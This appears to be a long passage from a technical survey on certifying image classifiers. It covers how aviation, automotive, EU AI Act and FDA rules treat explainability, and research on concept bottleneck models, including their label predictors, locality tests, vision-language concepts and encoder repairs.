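A traffic sign classifier in a car would fall under a different family of documents. ISO 26262, *Functional safety* (second edition, 2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Like DO-178C, it relies on tracing safety requirements through the design to the tests, and the work becomes more demanding as the risk rises.

Low sun can make a classifier read a 30 speed limit sign as an 80, even when the camera works and the code runs as written. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction. Developers look for situations that could trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and keep searching for others. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

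ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it argue that a component is safe, using evidence about its data, design, tests and behaviour on the road. Explainability can support that argument, but none of the three documents requires an interpretable model or gives the driver a right to know why the car read a sign as it did.

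A concept bottleneck could be useful under ISO 21448 because developers can use the concepts to organise their search for conditions that cause failures. They can list conditions that might make the "red border" score wrong, such as faded paint, snow and sodium street lighting, and test each one. This helps even if the scores are imperfect, because the tests check the decisions directly.

### The EU's AI Act

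The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) addresses understanding more directly than the vehicle standards do. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring as well as safety components of many products.

Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation deploying it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

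Article 86 gives some people the right to ask for an explanation of a decision that affects them. The right applies when an organisation uses a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses to reach a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The loan applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' example would have this right in Europe, because credit scoring is on the list.

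None of these articles contains the word "faithful". Article 86 presumably requires some degree of truth, since false reasons could hardly be meaningful to an applicant. But the explanation covers an organisation's decision, and the model may be one of several inputs to it. The Act sets no test for whether an explanation matches a model's computation, and it doesn't prescribe a type of model. Depending on the system, either the provider or an independent body assesses compliance, so the "certifier" can be the company that built the product.

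These duties are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing rules for aircraft and cars, rather than applying Articles 13 and 14 to them directly. EASA's rulemaking proposal is the first step for aviation. This process may turn the Act's general transparency requirements into detailed specifications for cockpits.

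### Medical devices

A model that grades knees from X-rays would be a medical device in the United States. Congress has exempted some software that advises doctors. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however well its output is explained, so adding a concept layer would not exempt the knee model from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

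In June 2024 the FDA published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with the Canadian and British regulators. These guiding principles describe transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. This qualifier implies that nobody can supply the logic for some devices. The principles are recommendations, and they allow a device to come with thorough evidence of performance but no account of how it reaches its results.

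The January 2025 draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes in more detail what manufacturers should tell the FDA and users. It includes an example of a model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, testing and weaknesses. Most of this information is about the product. A radiologist can learn from it how often the model errs on patients like hers, which she can't learn from the ten concept scores, but not why the model graded this particular knee as severe.

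### Could testing be enough?

All these regulators want evidence of performance, and few ask for much more. Some writers agree with this approach. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that demanding explanations can push medicine towards less accurate tools. Similarly, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current methods can explain individual decisions reliably, and prefer thorough validation.

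Two examples from aviation support this view. EASA says that a software tool may not need its own qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Werner and colleagues describe the other example, ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Its precalculated table is difficult to fit on certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks can compress the table, but they make errors. A hybrid design called a Safety Net keeps much of the compression while guaranteeing correct output. Nobody needs to know how the network represents the table, because the table gives the right answer for every entry.

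No such table exists for photographs of road signs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues more generally that no finite test set can establish correctness over a very large range of inputs. Researchers have therefore turned to formal verification, which proves that a network satisfies a property for all inputs in some range. An early tool, Reluplex, did this for ten properties of collision avoidance networks. The inputs to those networks are a few meaningful quantities, such as distance and speed, so people can write the properties down. Writing "contains a red border" as a condition on pixels is much harder.

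The numbers also limit what testing can show. If a system gets through n independent trials without failing, and p is its true failure rate, then the largest p that is still credible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For large aeroplanes, regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. A "major" failure, which usually corresponds to level C, may occur up to about once in 100,000 hours. Showing that rate would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred aircraft could fly in just over four months. Aviation rules set these rates for whole systems, not for software, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that testing can provide much more of the evidence needed at level C, the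 highest level EASA will accept at first, than at level A.

An explanation doesn't close the gap at level A, because no one knows how to turn "the model relies on the red border" into a failure rate. But it might expose a fault that the tests share with the training data. If every husky in both sets stands in snow, a classifier that detects snow will pass, and more images from the same source won't reveal the fault. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanations to the inspection of a structure, because they can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations. It grants that a model that never failed wouldn't need explanations.

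Advocates of testing can answer the husky example too. Koh and colleagues measured how much their bird models relied on the background by shuffling the backgrounds, without needing an explanation. But that test works only once somebody has thought of the background. A certifier's main worry is the correlation nobody has thought of, and looking inside the model could suggest what to test next. She can then check the suspicion with images, so an occasional misleading hint wastes only some time. But if an unfaithful explanation is offered as proof that the model doesn't rely on any such correlation, she will stop looking too early, and she would have been better off with more tests and no explanation.

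The table sets out what each text requires.

| Text | Faithful explanation | Explanation for users | Traceability | Evidence of performance | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | No | No | Requirements to code and tests | Tests based on requirements | None prescribed |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (guidance) | "Validity", with no means of compliance | Yes, from Level 1B | Requirements to data, model and tests | Yes, including generalisation and robustness | None prescribed |
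| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No | Safety requirements to design and tests | Yes, including the search for hazardous situations | None prescribed |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not stated; "meaningful" under Article 86 | Yes, for deployers, overseers and some affected people | Documentation and logs | Yes, including accuracy and robustness | None prescribed |
| FDA transparency principles (recommendations) | No; logic "when available" | Information about use, performance and limits | Left to general quality rules | Yes | None prescribed |

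## From concepts to the decision

A certifier can inspect the label predictor more fully than any other part of a concept bottleneck, because it has few inputs and each has a name. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each concept score cᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds the products to a constant b, and converts the total s to a probability:

s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ, P(y = 1) = σ(s).

The product wᵢcᵢ is what concept i contributes to the decision. Take an invented predictor of severe arthritis with two hard concepts:

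s = −2 + 1.5 · (bone spurs) + 2 · (narrowed joint).

A knee with both spurs and narrowing scores −2 + 1.5 + 2 = 1.5, a probability of 0.82. Without the narrowing, the score drops to −0.5, a probability of 0.38. If the model calls a knee severe above 0.5, this calculation supports a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the decision would have differed if something else had been different. Here, the model would not have called the knee severe if it had not scored the joint as narrowed. Koh and colleagues give nearly the same sentence as an example of what their models can explain. It assumes that the spur score stays the same, which might not happen in a real patient, since spurs and narrowing are signs of the same disease.

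A concept's contribution to a score is its weight times its input value, so a large weight does not always mean a large contribution. If the inputs are logits, a concept with a weight of 0.5 and a logit of 8 contributes 4, twice as much as one with a weight of 2 and a logit of 1. If there are several classes, each has its own weights, and only the differences between them affect the prediction, so a "red wing" concept with a weight of 3 for two species does not help distinguish them.

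Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor in their bird model but a small three-layer network in their knee model. A radiologist can't work out the knee model's answer from a list of weights, but she can still change a concept score and rerun the model. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) points out that the link between concepts and diagnosis is often nonlinear and may be unknown to the doctor, so she may need the model to see how the change affects the diagnosis.

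Laguna and colleagues also show that such questions don't require a bottleneck. They trained a concept probe on an ordinary network, changed the network's activations just enough for the probe to give the desired concepts, and let the network finish its calculation. After fine-tuning for this purpose, their chest X-ray networks responded better to concept edits than CBMs did. With a bottleneck, however, a certifier can sometimes check the answer to every possible question in advance.

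### Checking every combination

The invented predictor has only four possible inputs.

| Bone spurs | Narrowed joint | Score | Probability of severe arthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Absent | Present | 0 | 0.50 |
| Present | Absent | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Absent | Absent | −2 | 0.12 |

Only the first row is above 0.5, so the model classifies a knee as severe only when both narrowing and spurs are present. This isn't obvious from the weights, which make narrowing look more decisive.

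Ten hard concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which a computer can test almost instantly. The certifier can then check rules such as "never call a knee severe if all ten concepts are absent" or "adding a sign of disease never lowers the predicted severity". To check the second rule, she compares 512 pairs of inputs for each concept, or 5,120 pairs in all. If every pair passes, she has proved that the label predictor follows the rule. This works even if the label predictor is a deep network, because she looks only at its inputs and outputs. The real knee concepts are graded, but ten concepts with four levels each would still have only about a million combinations.

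The 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations of values, which would take roughly 10¹⁷ years to check at a billion a second. If the predictor is linear, the certifier doesn't have to check them all. To test whether the arthritis model could call a knee severe without narrowing, she sets narrowing to 0 and every other concept to whichever value raises the score most. This gives a score of −0.5, so the model can't. With 112 concepts, she would still need only one such calculation per rule.

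The same calculation works for probabilities, because a weighted sum reaches its highest value when each input is at one end of its range. Logits are unbounded, so a large enough spur logit could outweigh the absence of narrowing, and developers would have to cap the logits before anyone could prove the rule.

Soft scores cause more trouble in a nonlinear predictor. If the output is 4c(1 − c) for a single concept c, it is 0 when c is 0 or 1, but 1 when c is 0.5, so checking only the hard values, 0 and 1, would miss the problem. Formal verification tools like Reluplex could in principle check a small multi-layer predictor, since its inputs are concepts instead of pixels. Developers can also round the scores, but this can lower accuracy. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.2% accuracy on the bird photographs for a CBM with soft concepts and 63.6% with hard ones.

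### Too many weights, or too simple a formula

Even a linear model that identifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts has 22,400 weights. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) penalises weights during training until only 25 to 35 per class are nonzero. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) instead counts the concepts that contribute to each decision. This suits a reviewer examining a single case, because an absent hard concept has a value of zero and its weight doesn't affect the decision. Using fewer concepts generally lowers accuracy.

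Sparsity also matters because a dense linear layer can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* recounts findings that such a layer can match an ordinary network's accuracy when the number of concepts approaches the number of features in the underlying network. Even random words work as concepts, because the layer has enough inputs to reconstruct those features. A certifier could therefore read every weight in such a model without learning the real reasons for its decisions.

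A linear formula can also be too simple. Vemuri and colleagues give the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown depending on its surroundings. A weighted sum can give each colour a positive weight, but it can't express "one or the other, but not both".

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) encountered this limit in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, where a model had to add the two digits in a picture. The concepts were the digits themselves, and each possible sum was a separate yes-or-no question. For the question "is the sum nine?", the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 5) should get a yes, and (3, 5) and (4, 6) should get a no. But the two groups contain the same digits in the same positions, so a linear predictor gives them the same total score and can't put both yes pairs above the threshold and both no pairs below it. The linear model got 0% of the pictures right,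 and a multi-layer predictor got 97.4%.

### Logical rules

Vemuri and colleagues add logic while keeping the model trainable. They pair concepts and pass each pair through a gate, such as "and", "implies" or "exactly one of". The gates work on soft scores, so "exactly one of a and b" becomes a + b − 2ab. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82, while 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.18. A linear layer then takes a weighted sum of the gate outputs.

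Accuracy on birds rose to 81.1%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary CBM and 72.6% for one with a multi-layer predictor. As well as single weights, a certifier can now read relations between concepts, for example that a grasshopper sparrow is mainly grey or has an olive belly, but not both. However, random pairings of concepts did as well as learned ones, which Vemuri and colleagues attribute partly to redundancy among the gates. Many different sets of rules could presumably have given the same accuracy, so she shouldn't treat any one rule as a discovery about sparrows.

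Strict rules are easier to check but fail more easily. A rule of the form "A and B and C" fails if the encoder gets any of them wrong. If each of 112 concepts had a 3% error rate and the errors were independent, all 112 would be right in only about 3% of images. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) found that models built on such rules did well with small concept sets but had close to 100% error on two datasets with more than 100 concepts.

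### A rulebook and a selector

Debot and colleagues' model learns a rulebook. Each rule lists concepts that must be present and concepts that must be absent, and any other concepts don't affect it. For each image, a neural network called the selector chooses a rule, and the model applies it to the predicted concepts. A certifier can read the whole rulebook before deployment, and experts can add their own rules during training.

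She can also verify it without knowing how the selector works, by requiring a property to hold for every rule the selector might choose. Debot and colleagues used a simple program to check all combinations of the twelve concepts in a model of celebrity faces, and proved that the model never predicted wavy hair for a face it had scored as bald. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends this check to models that also derive some concepts from others, so a certifier could test whether "black wings" always rules out "white wings".

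But the selector uses the image to pick a rule, and that choice may affect the grade more than the rules themselves do. Suppose the rulebook has two sensible rules, "severe if there are spurs" and "severe if the joint is narrowed". The certifier can prove that the model never calls a knee severe unless it has spurs or a narrowed joint. But if a knee has spurs and a joint of normal width, the grade depends on which rule the selector picks, and nobody can tell from the concepts which one that will be.

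Debot and colleagues prove that, given one rule that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that requires none, the selector can produce any answer for any image, whatever the concepts are. They discourage this by training each rule to resemble the concepts of the positive examples it applies to, and a certifier would notice such odd rules. Their accuracy results still suggest that the predictions depend a good deal on the selector. On the celebrity faces, predictors restricted to the concepts got about 50%, the rulebook model 63.2% and an ordinary network 65.3%.

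De Santis and colleagues keep the selector but let it choose among a few formulas, such as weighted sums, which work better with many concepts. They concede that the selector is still a black box. They also found that multi-layer predictors were rarely the best choice, because simpler formulas often matched or beat them. A certifier could reasonably ask a developer to justify using one.

### Fixed connections and causal graphs

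*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the designer draws a graph of which concepts can affect which classes, and the model removes every other connection. In the paper's model for clothing pictures, "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops". A certifier can confirm this from the connections, without reading any weights.

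How much accuracy the restricted model loses depends on the concepts. With eight clothing concepts, it got 57.1% and an ordinary CBM got 91.2%. But even the true values of those concepts allow at most 60% accuracy, because "tops" doesn't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. The ordinary CBM must therefore have used other information. With three more concepts, both models got about 92%. On birds, the restricted model got 71.1% and the ordinary CBM 73.8%. The restricted model took up to 2.4 times as long to train. These figures are for the version without an optional side channel.

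*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the graph follow real causes. Its example is a lung cancer model with the concepts "cough" and "smoker". An ordinary CBM connects both directly to the diagnosis, so a reader might wrongly conclude that treating the cough would lower the risk of cancer. The paper's model instead computes each concept from its causes in the graph.

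A certifier can check which paths an influence can take by fixing a concept by hand. De Felice and colleagues invented a biased hiring rule in which "attractive" affected "qualified", which affected "should be hired". When they fixed "qualified" in their model, the effect of attractiveness on hiring fell to zero. In a linear CBM, the effect was still 21.9%, because "attractive" had its own connection to the decision.

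Accuracy was at most about two points below an ordinary network's, but Kalampalikis and colleagues measured training times 3 to 15 times as long as a standard CBM's. The graph can also be wrong. De Felice and colleagues built theirs from data with help from a language model, and counted 18 mistakes on a simulated insurance problem whose true graph has 52 connections. The formulas are weighted sums, but another network sets new weights for every image, so a certifier could approve the graph and still not know how strongly each cause will count in a given case. De Santis and colleagues object that two other models of this kind can produce an unlimited number of formulas, so nobody can inspect them all in advance.

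### Correct rules about the wrong things

A large weight doesn't even show that a concept matters more than the concepts that occur with it in the data. Suppose every knee in the training set had both spurs and narrowing, or neither. The formulas −2 + 3.5 · (spurs) and −2 + 3.5 · (narrowing) would then fit as well as the original one. For a new patient with spurs but no narrowing, the first would give a probability of 0.82 and the second 0.12. Which formula the developers get depends on details of the training, so a certifier who reads a weight of 3.5 for spurs learns how the model will behave but nothing about arthritis. The same problem could easily arise with the bird data, which have only one row of concepts per species.

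The rules can also be right while the concepts are wrong. A driving system might have the verified rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" but an encoder that scores every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The car still stops whenever it should. But if somebody reuses the encoder in an ambulance that may pass red lights, the ambulance will treat pedestrians as red lights and fail to stop for them.

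*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut: the model predicts the right labels and satisfies the rules, but attaches the concepts to the wrong things. More driving scenes wouldn't necessarily help, even if they included every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the correct and faulty models give the same answers on all of them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can happen even when developers fix the rules in advance, and reports that combinations of natural mitigation strategies often failed. Concept annotations make a complete swap much less likely, because training then penalises it. But a certifier can't tell from the label predictor whether the annotations worked, so she has to test the encoder on images.

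## From the input to the named concepts

The bottleneck moves the opaque part of a model into the concept encoder but doesn't remove it, so nobody can follow how the model gets from pixels to a concept such as "red border".

If the encoder is accurate, a high "red border" score means that the picture probably contains a red border, but the encoder may have responded to something else, such as the sign's triangular shape or the country road behind it. These cues work just as well as long as they appear with red borders. When they appear without one, the score will be wrong, and so will any explanation that relies on it.

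### Maps of the pixels that matter

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tried to find out which pixels the concept scores depend on. They trained CBMs on the knee and bird data that Koh and colleagues had used, then applied three attribution methods, each of which produces a saliency map showing which pixels contributed to a score.

The simplest method takes the gradient, meaning how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline picture, here random noise, and changes it gradually into the real one. If pixel i has the value bᵢ in the baseline and xᵢ in the picture, its share of the score is

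(xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient for pixel i along the way from b to x).

A concept like "wing pattern" consists of separate scores for solid, spotted and striped wings, so Margeloiu and colleagues averaged the three maps.

The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods, and those for "bill shape" also concentrated on areas other than the bill. Yet both models had scored these concepts correctly in those pictures. Independent training didn't help, although it trains the encoder without using the class label. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

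That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the published maps cover a few bird concepts and no knee concepts. A map of the whole bird does at least separate the bird from the background.

The maps may also be wrong. A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, so it raises the same doubts about faithfulness as any other explanation of that kind. If a map leaves out the leg, the encoder may not have used the leg, or the map may fail to show its influence. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are ill-suited to concept bottlenecks. A more direct test is to change the leg and see whether the score changes.

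### Covering parts of the picture

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, such as the tail for "tail colour". An encoder respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect the concept's score.

The masking test measures how far a concept's score moves when the region of that concept is blacked out, and how far it moves when the region of an unrelated concept is blacked out. The score should move a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The test images were bird photographs from CUB, everyday scenes from the COCO dataset (where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons), and simple pictures of triangles and squares.

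| Pictures | Model | Change when its own region is covered | Change when another region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | Ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Birds | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

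In the bird images, it made almost no difference which part they covered. The model could still predict a tail's colour when the tail was hidden, apparently from the body or head. This supports Margeloiu and colleagues' finding without relying on saliency maps. Filling the covered area with average colours instead of black gave similar results.

Raman and colleagues recommend newer designs such as the probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a range of possible values. The bird results are weak support for this recommendation. The model's scores hardly changed when the irrelevant part was covered, but the same was true of the relevant part, so a stable "tail colour" score doesn't show that the model is looking at the tail. On the everyday scenes, the probabilistic model responded three times as strongly to the relevant region as to the irrelevant one, though both changes were small.

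A harsher test keeps the concept's own region fixed and searches for whatever change elsewhere moves the score most. For k concepts, the result is

(1/k) · Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

where x′ can be any picture that matches x inside the region of concept j. Zero is ideal, and 1 means that changes elsewhere can move every score from one extreme to the other.

Raman and colleagues ran this test on the triangles and squares. They had placed the shapes independently, so information about the left shape could not help an encoder identify the right one. All the encoders recognised every shape. Even so, the result was at least 0.4 for all of them and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. Stopping the training early, penalising large weights and training on manipulated pictures didn't solve the problem without reducing accuracy.

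Many of the manipulated pictures would never occur in practice, and the seven-layer encoder did well when the researchers only covered a shape. The test on manipulated pictures matters most where someone might tamper with the input, such as by putting stickers on a road sign. Raman and colleagues also found pictures with much smaller changes that still fooled the encoder almost completely.

### Concepts that occur together

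When an encoder infers a tail's colour from the head, it is usually because the head predicts the colour well in the training data. Suppose the training pictures show only triangles with a red border and blue circles without one. Four different encoders would then score "red border" perfectly, and their answers would differ only on signs that the training data don't contain.

| What the encoder responds to | Triangle with red border | Circle without | Circle with red border | Triangle without |
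|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red border | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test set from the same source can't distinguish these encoders, however large it is. All four would also predict "triangular shape" correctly if they used the same output for it.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect, because many weak clues can add up. Raman and colleagues give a bound for this. Suppose an encoder already recognises some concepts perfectly, and s rules link them to a further concept, such as "if the breast is white, the tail is white". Each rule is right at least 1 − α of the time and applies to at least a share β of the pictures. Some predictor that uses only the known concepts then has an error of at most

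α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The second term is the chance that no rule applies, if the rules apply independently. With ten rules that are right 95% of the time and each apply to 30% of the birds, the bound on the error is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. An encoder could thus reach about 92% accuracy on "white tail" even with the tail removed from every photograph.

When nobody has annotated the concepts, the data do even less to determine them. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) constructed a set of points in six clusters that a model can classify accurately using any of seven combinations of concepts. They therefore suggest generating several combinations and letting an expert choose, and their best methods found six of the seven. But an expert who chooses the most sensible-looking combination is judging plausibility, and the other combinations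 fit the data just as well.

More varied training data help encoders score a concept consistently when other concepts change. Raman and colleagues trained encoders on between a quarter and all of the concept combinations in their data. They then compared pairs of real pictures that shared one concept but differed in others, and measured the largest gap between the two scores for the shared concept. With half of the combinations, the gap fell to 0.06 on pictures of eight shapes and to 0.14 on birds and everyday scenes. Encoders that saw more combinations also saw more pictures, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data.

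Correlations between concepts can be useful. A radiologist who sees bone spurs rightly looks harder for a narrowed joint. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) describes pictures of digits in which colour is correlated with number. A model that has learned this correlation can infer the number from either the shape or the colour, which makes it more accurate. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied how such correlations affect information leakage.

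A reader can't tell from a single score how much the encoder detected in the input and how much it inferred. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps some of the inference separate by adding a small module, which records how the concepts vary together, to a trained CBM. On birds, this raised species accuracy from 67.4% to 68.4% and left concept accuracy at 94.9%. Users can switch the module off to get the original predictions back. But the original encoder is unchanged, so it keeps any correlations it has learned.

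### One set of labels per species

Koh and colleagues' version of CUB makes the problem worse. All photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so a photograph of a bird from behind may still be labelled "striped breast". During training, the encoder is penalised for giving that concept a low score, even though no stripes are visible in the photograph.

The encoder can avoid the penalty by recognising the species from the back and wings and then giving the concept scores that go with that species. An encoder that did this perfectly would have a concept accuracy of 100%. But the display would suggest that the model detected a striped breast and used it to identify a certain sparrow, when the model had identified the sparrow first and then reported the breast that such sparrows usually have.

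Nobody has shown that CUB models work entirely like this. But Raman and colleagues also think that hidden body parts may explain some of their results, since an encoder can only predict the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird. Even masks extending 30% of the image's width from the tail's centre barely changed the confident predictions about tails.

The test photographs have the same kind of labels, so high concept accuracy on them doesn't rule this out. Part of the 3% concept error in the 2020 study could even come from encoders that correctly identified what was visible. Developers could go back to CUB's noisier labels for individual photographs, or mark hidden parts as "not visible" and leave them out of the concept error.

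The knee data are better in this respect, apart from the zeros that Koh and colleagues filled in, because two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. Developers of a traffic sign classifier will be tempted to use the same shortcut as with the birds, since describing each type of sign once takes far less work than describing every photograph.

### Concepts from vision-language models

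Developers don't need people to label the concepts in each picture if they use a vision-language model, which has learned from captioned pictures to relate images to text. The label-free CBM is a common design of this type. Developers first use a language model to suggest concepts that would help to recognise each class. They then use CLIP, a vision-language model, to convert each training picture and each concept phrase into a list of numbers, and measure how similar the two lists are. They train the concept encoder to reproduce these similarities, and finally fit a sparse linear label predictor.

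Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared models' concept annotations with human ones and found that their quality varied widely. On bird photographs, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO reported were present, and it found 90% of those that were present. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, its figures were 18% and 64%. CLIP did best on the shapes, with about 30% on both measures.

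Colours and shapes are common concepts, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures differed too much from the models' training data. They used fairly small vision-language models and expected larger ones to do better at a higher cost, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date. The variation between datasets is the more lasting finding, because a model's good results on birds did not indicate how well it would do on shapes.

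In a follow-up, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, tested whether a few human annotations could repair the concepts. Their hybrid model uses the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for pictures. Experts annotate concepts on 340 pictures. For a new picture, a statistical method called a Gaussian process infers the concepts from the annotated pictures nearest to it, where the similarity of two pictures with lists z and z′ is proportional to

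exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²).

The length ρ, which the method learns from the data, determines how far away an annotation still influences the scores of other pictures. A picture far from all the annotated ones gets an uncertain score.

The table compares the hybrid with a label-free CBM and with an ordinary CBM trained on all the human annotations. All three had to use the same human-written list of concepts. The label columns give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The concept columns give the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

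| Task | Ordinary CBM: label | Ordinary CBM: concepts | Label-free CBM: label | Label-free CBM: concepts | Hybrid: label | Hybrid: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a red pill shape | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Gender of a celebrity | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Bird species | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Harmless or malignant skin lesion | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

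The label-free model identified birds almost as well as the ordinary CBM, but its concept scores were no better than guesses. Its answers alone would give a reviewer no reason to suspect this, and the concepts listed beside each answer would look sensible.

The hybrid recovered most of the lost concept accuracy. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated than those of the other models, meaning that about 80% of the pictures it gives a probability of 0.8 do show the concept. Calibration may be as useful as accuracy to a reviewer deciding which score to double-check.

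It did less to keep the concepts apart. Debole and colleagues measured this by training another model to work out the true concepts from the scores. If Pⱼ is the share of a score's usefulness that goes to predicting concept j, the score's disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σⱼ Pⱼ · logₖ Pⱼ.

A score that is useful for only one concept gets 1. With ten concepts, a score equally useful for two of them gets about 0.70. On the celebrity faces, the average was 0.75 for the ordinary CBM, 0.40 for the hybrid and 0.29 for the label-free model. In the earlier study, one model trained on automatic annotations mixed up other concepts with "goatee" and "wearing lipstick", both of which are strong clues to a celebrity's gender.

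"Label-free" therefore describes only the training. For certification, someone still has to annotate enough images by hand to check whether the scores match the concepts they are named after.

### Repairing the encoder

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, is meant to separate the concepts inside the network. It transforms a layer so that its outputs are uncorrelated across the training data, then rotates it so that each output lines up with one concept. This should keep one concept's score from tracking another's, but it works less well for concepts that occur together. If every red-bordered sign in the data is a triangle, accurate scores for "red border" and "triangular shape" would be correlated, so two uncorrelated scores can't both be accurate.

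*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) bases concepts on prototypes that people can look at. The model divides a picture into parts and matches each part to one of a few learned prototypes. One decoder draws the prototype as an image, and another lists its concepts, which the model assigns to the part. A certifier can check every prototype's image against its concepts before deployment, and would see, for example, if a prototype labelled "red border" was a triangle with no border.

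This lets a certifier inspect what a concept means, which a bare score does not. Developers have to do extra work to supply the division into parts, which the paper describes as worthwhile. A neural network still chooses the prototype for each part. The certifier can confirm that the "red border" prototype has a red border, but she needs test pictures to find out whether the network chooses it for the right signs.

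Developers can also delete concepts that shouldn't matter. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tried this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Six people marked the concepts in each model that seemed irrelevant, such as "beach" and "forest". The researchers removed these and measured accuracy on the group of pictures the model classified worst, for example water birds on land.

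One of their models used concepts in words, and the other used typical image patches as concepts.

| Treatment | Concepts in words: worst group | Image patches: worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Removal | 13.9% | 74.4% |
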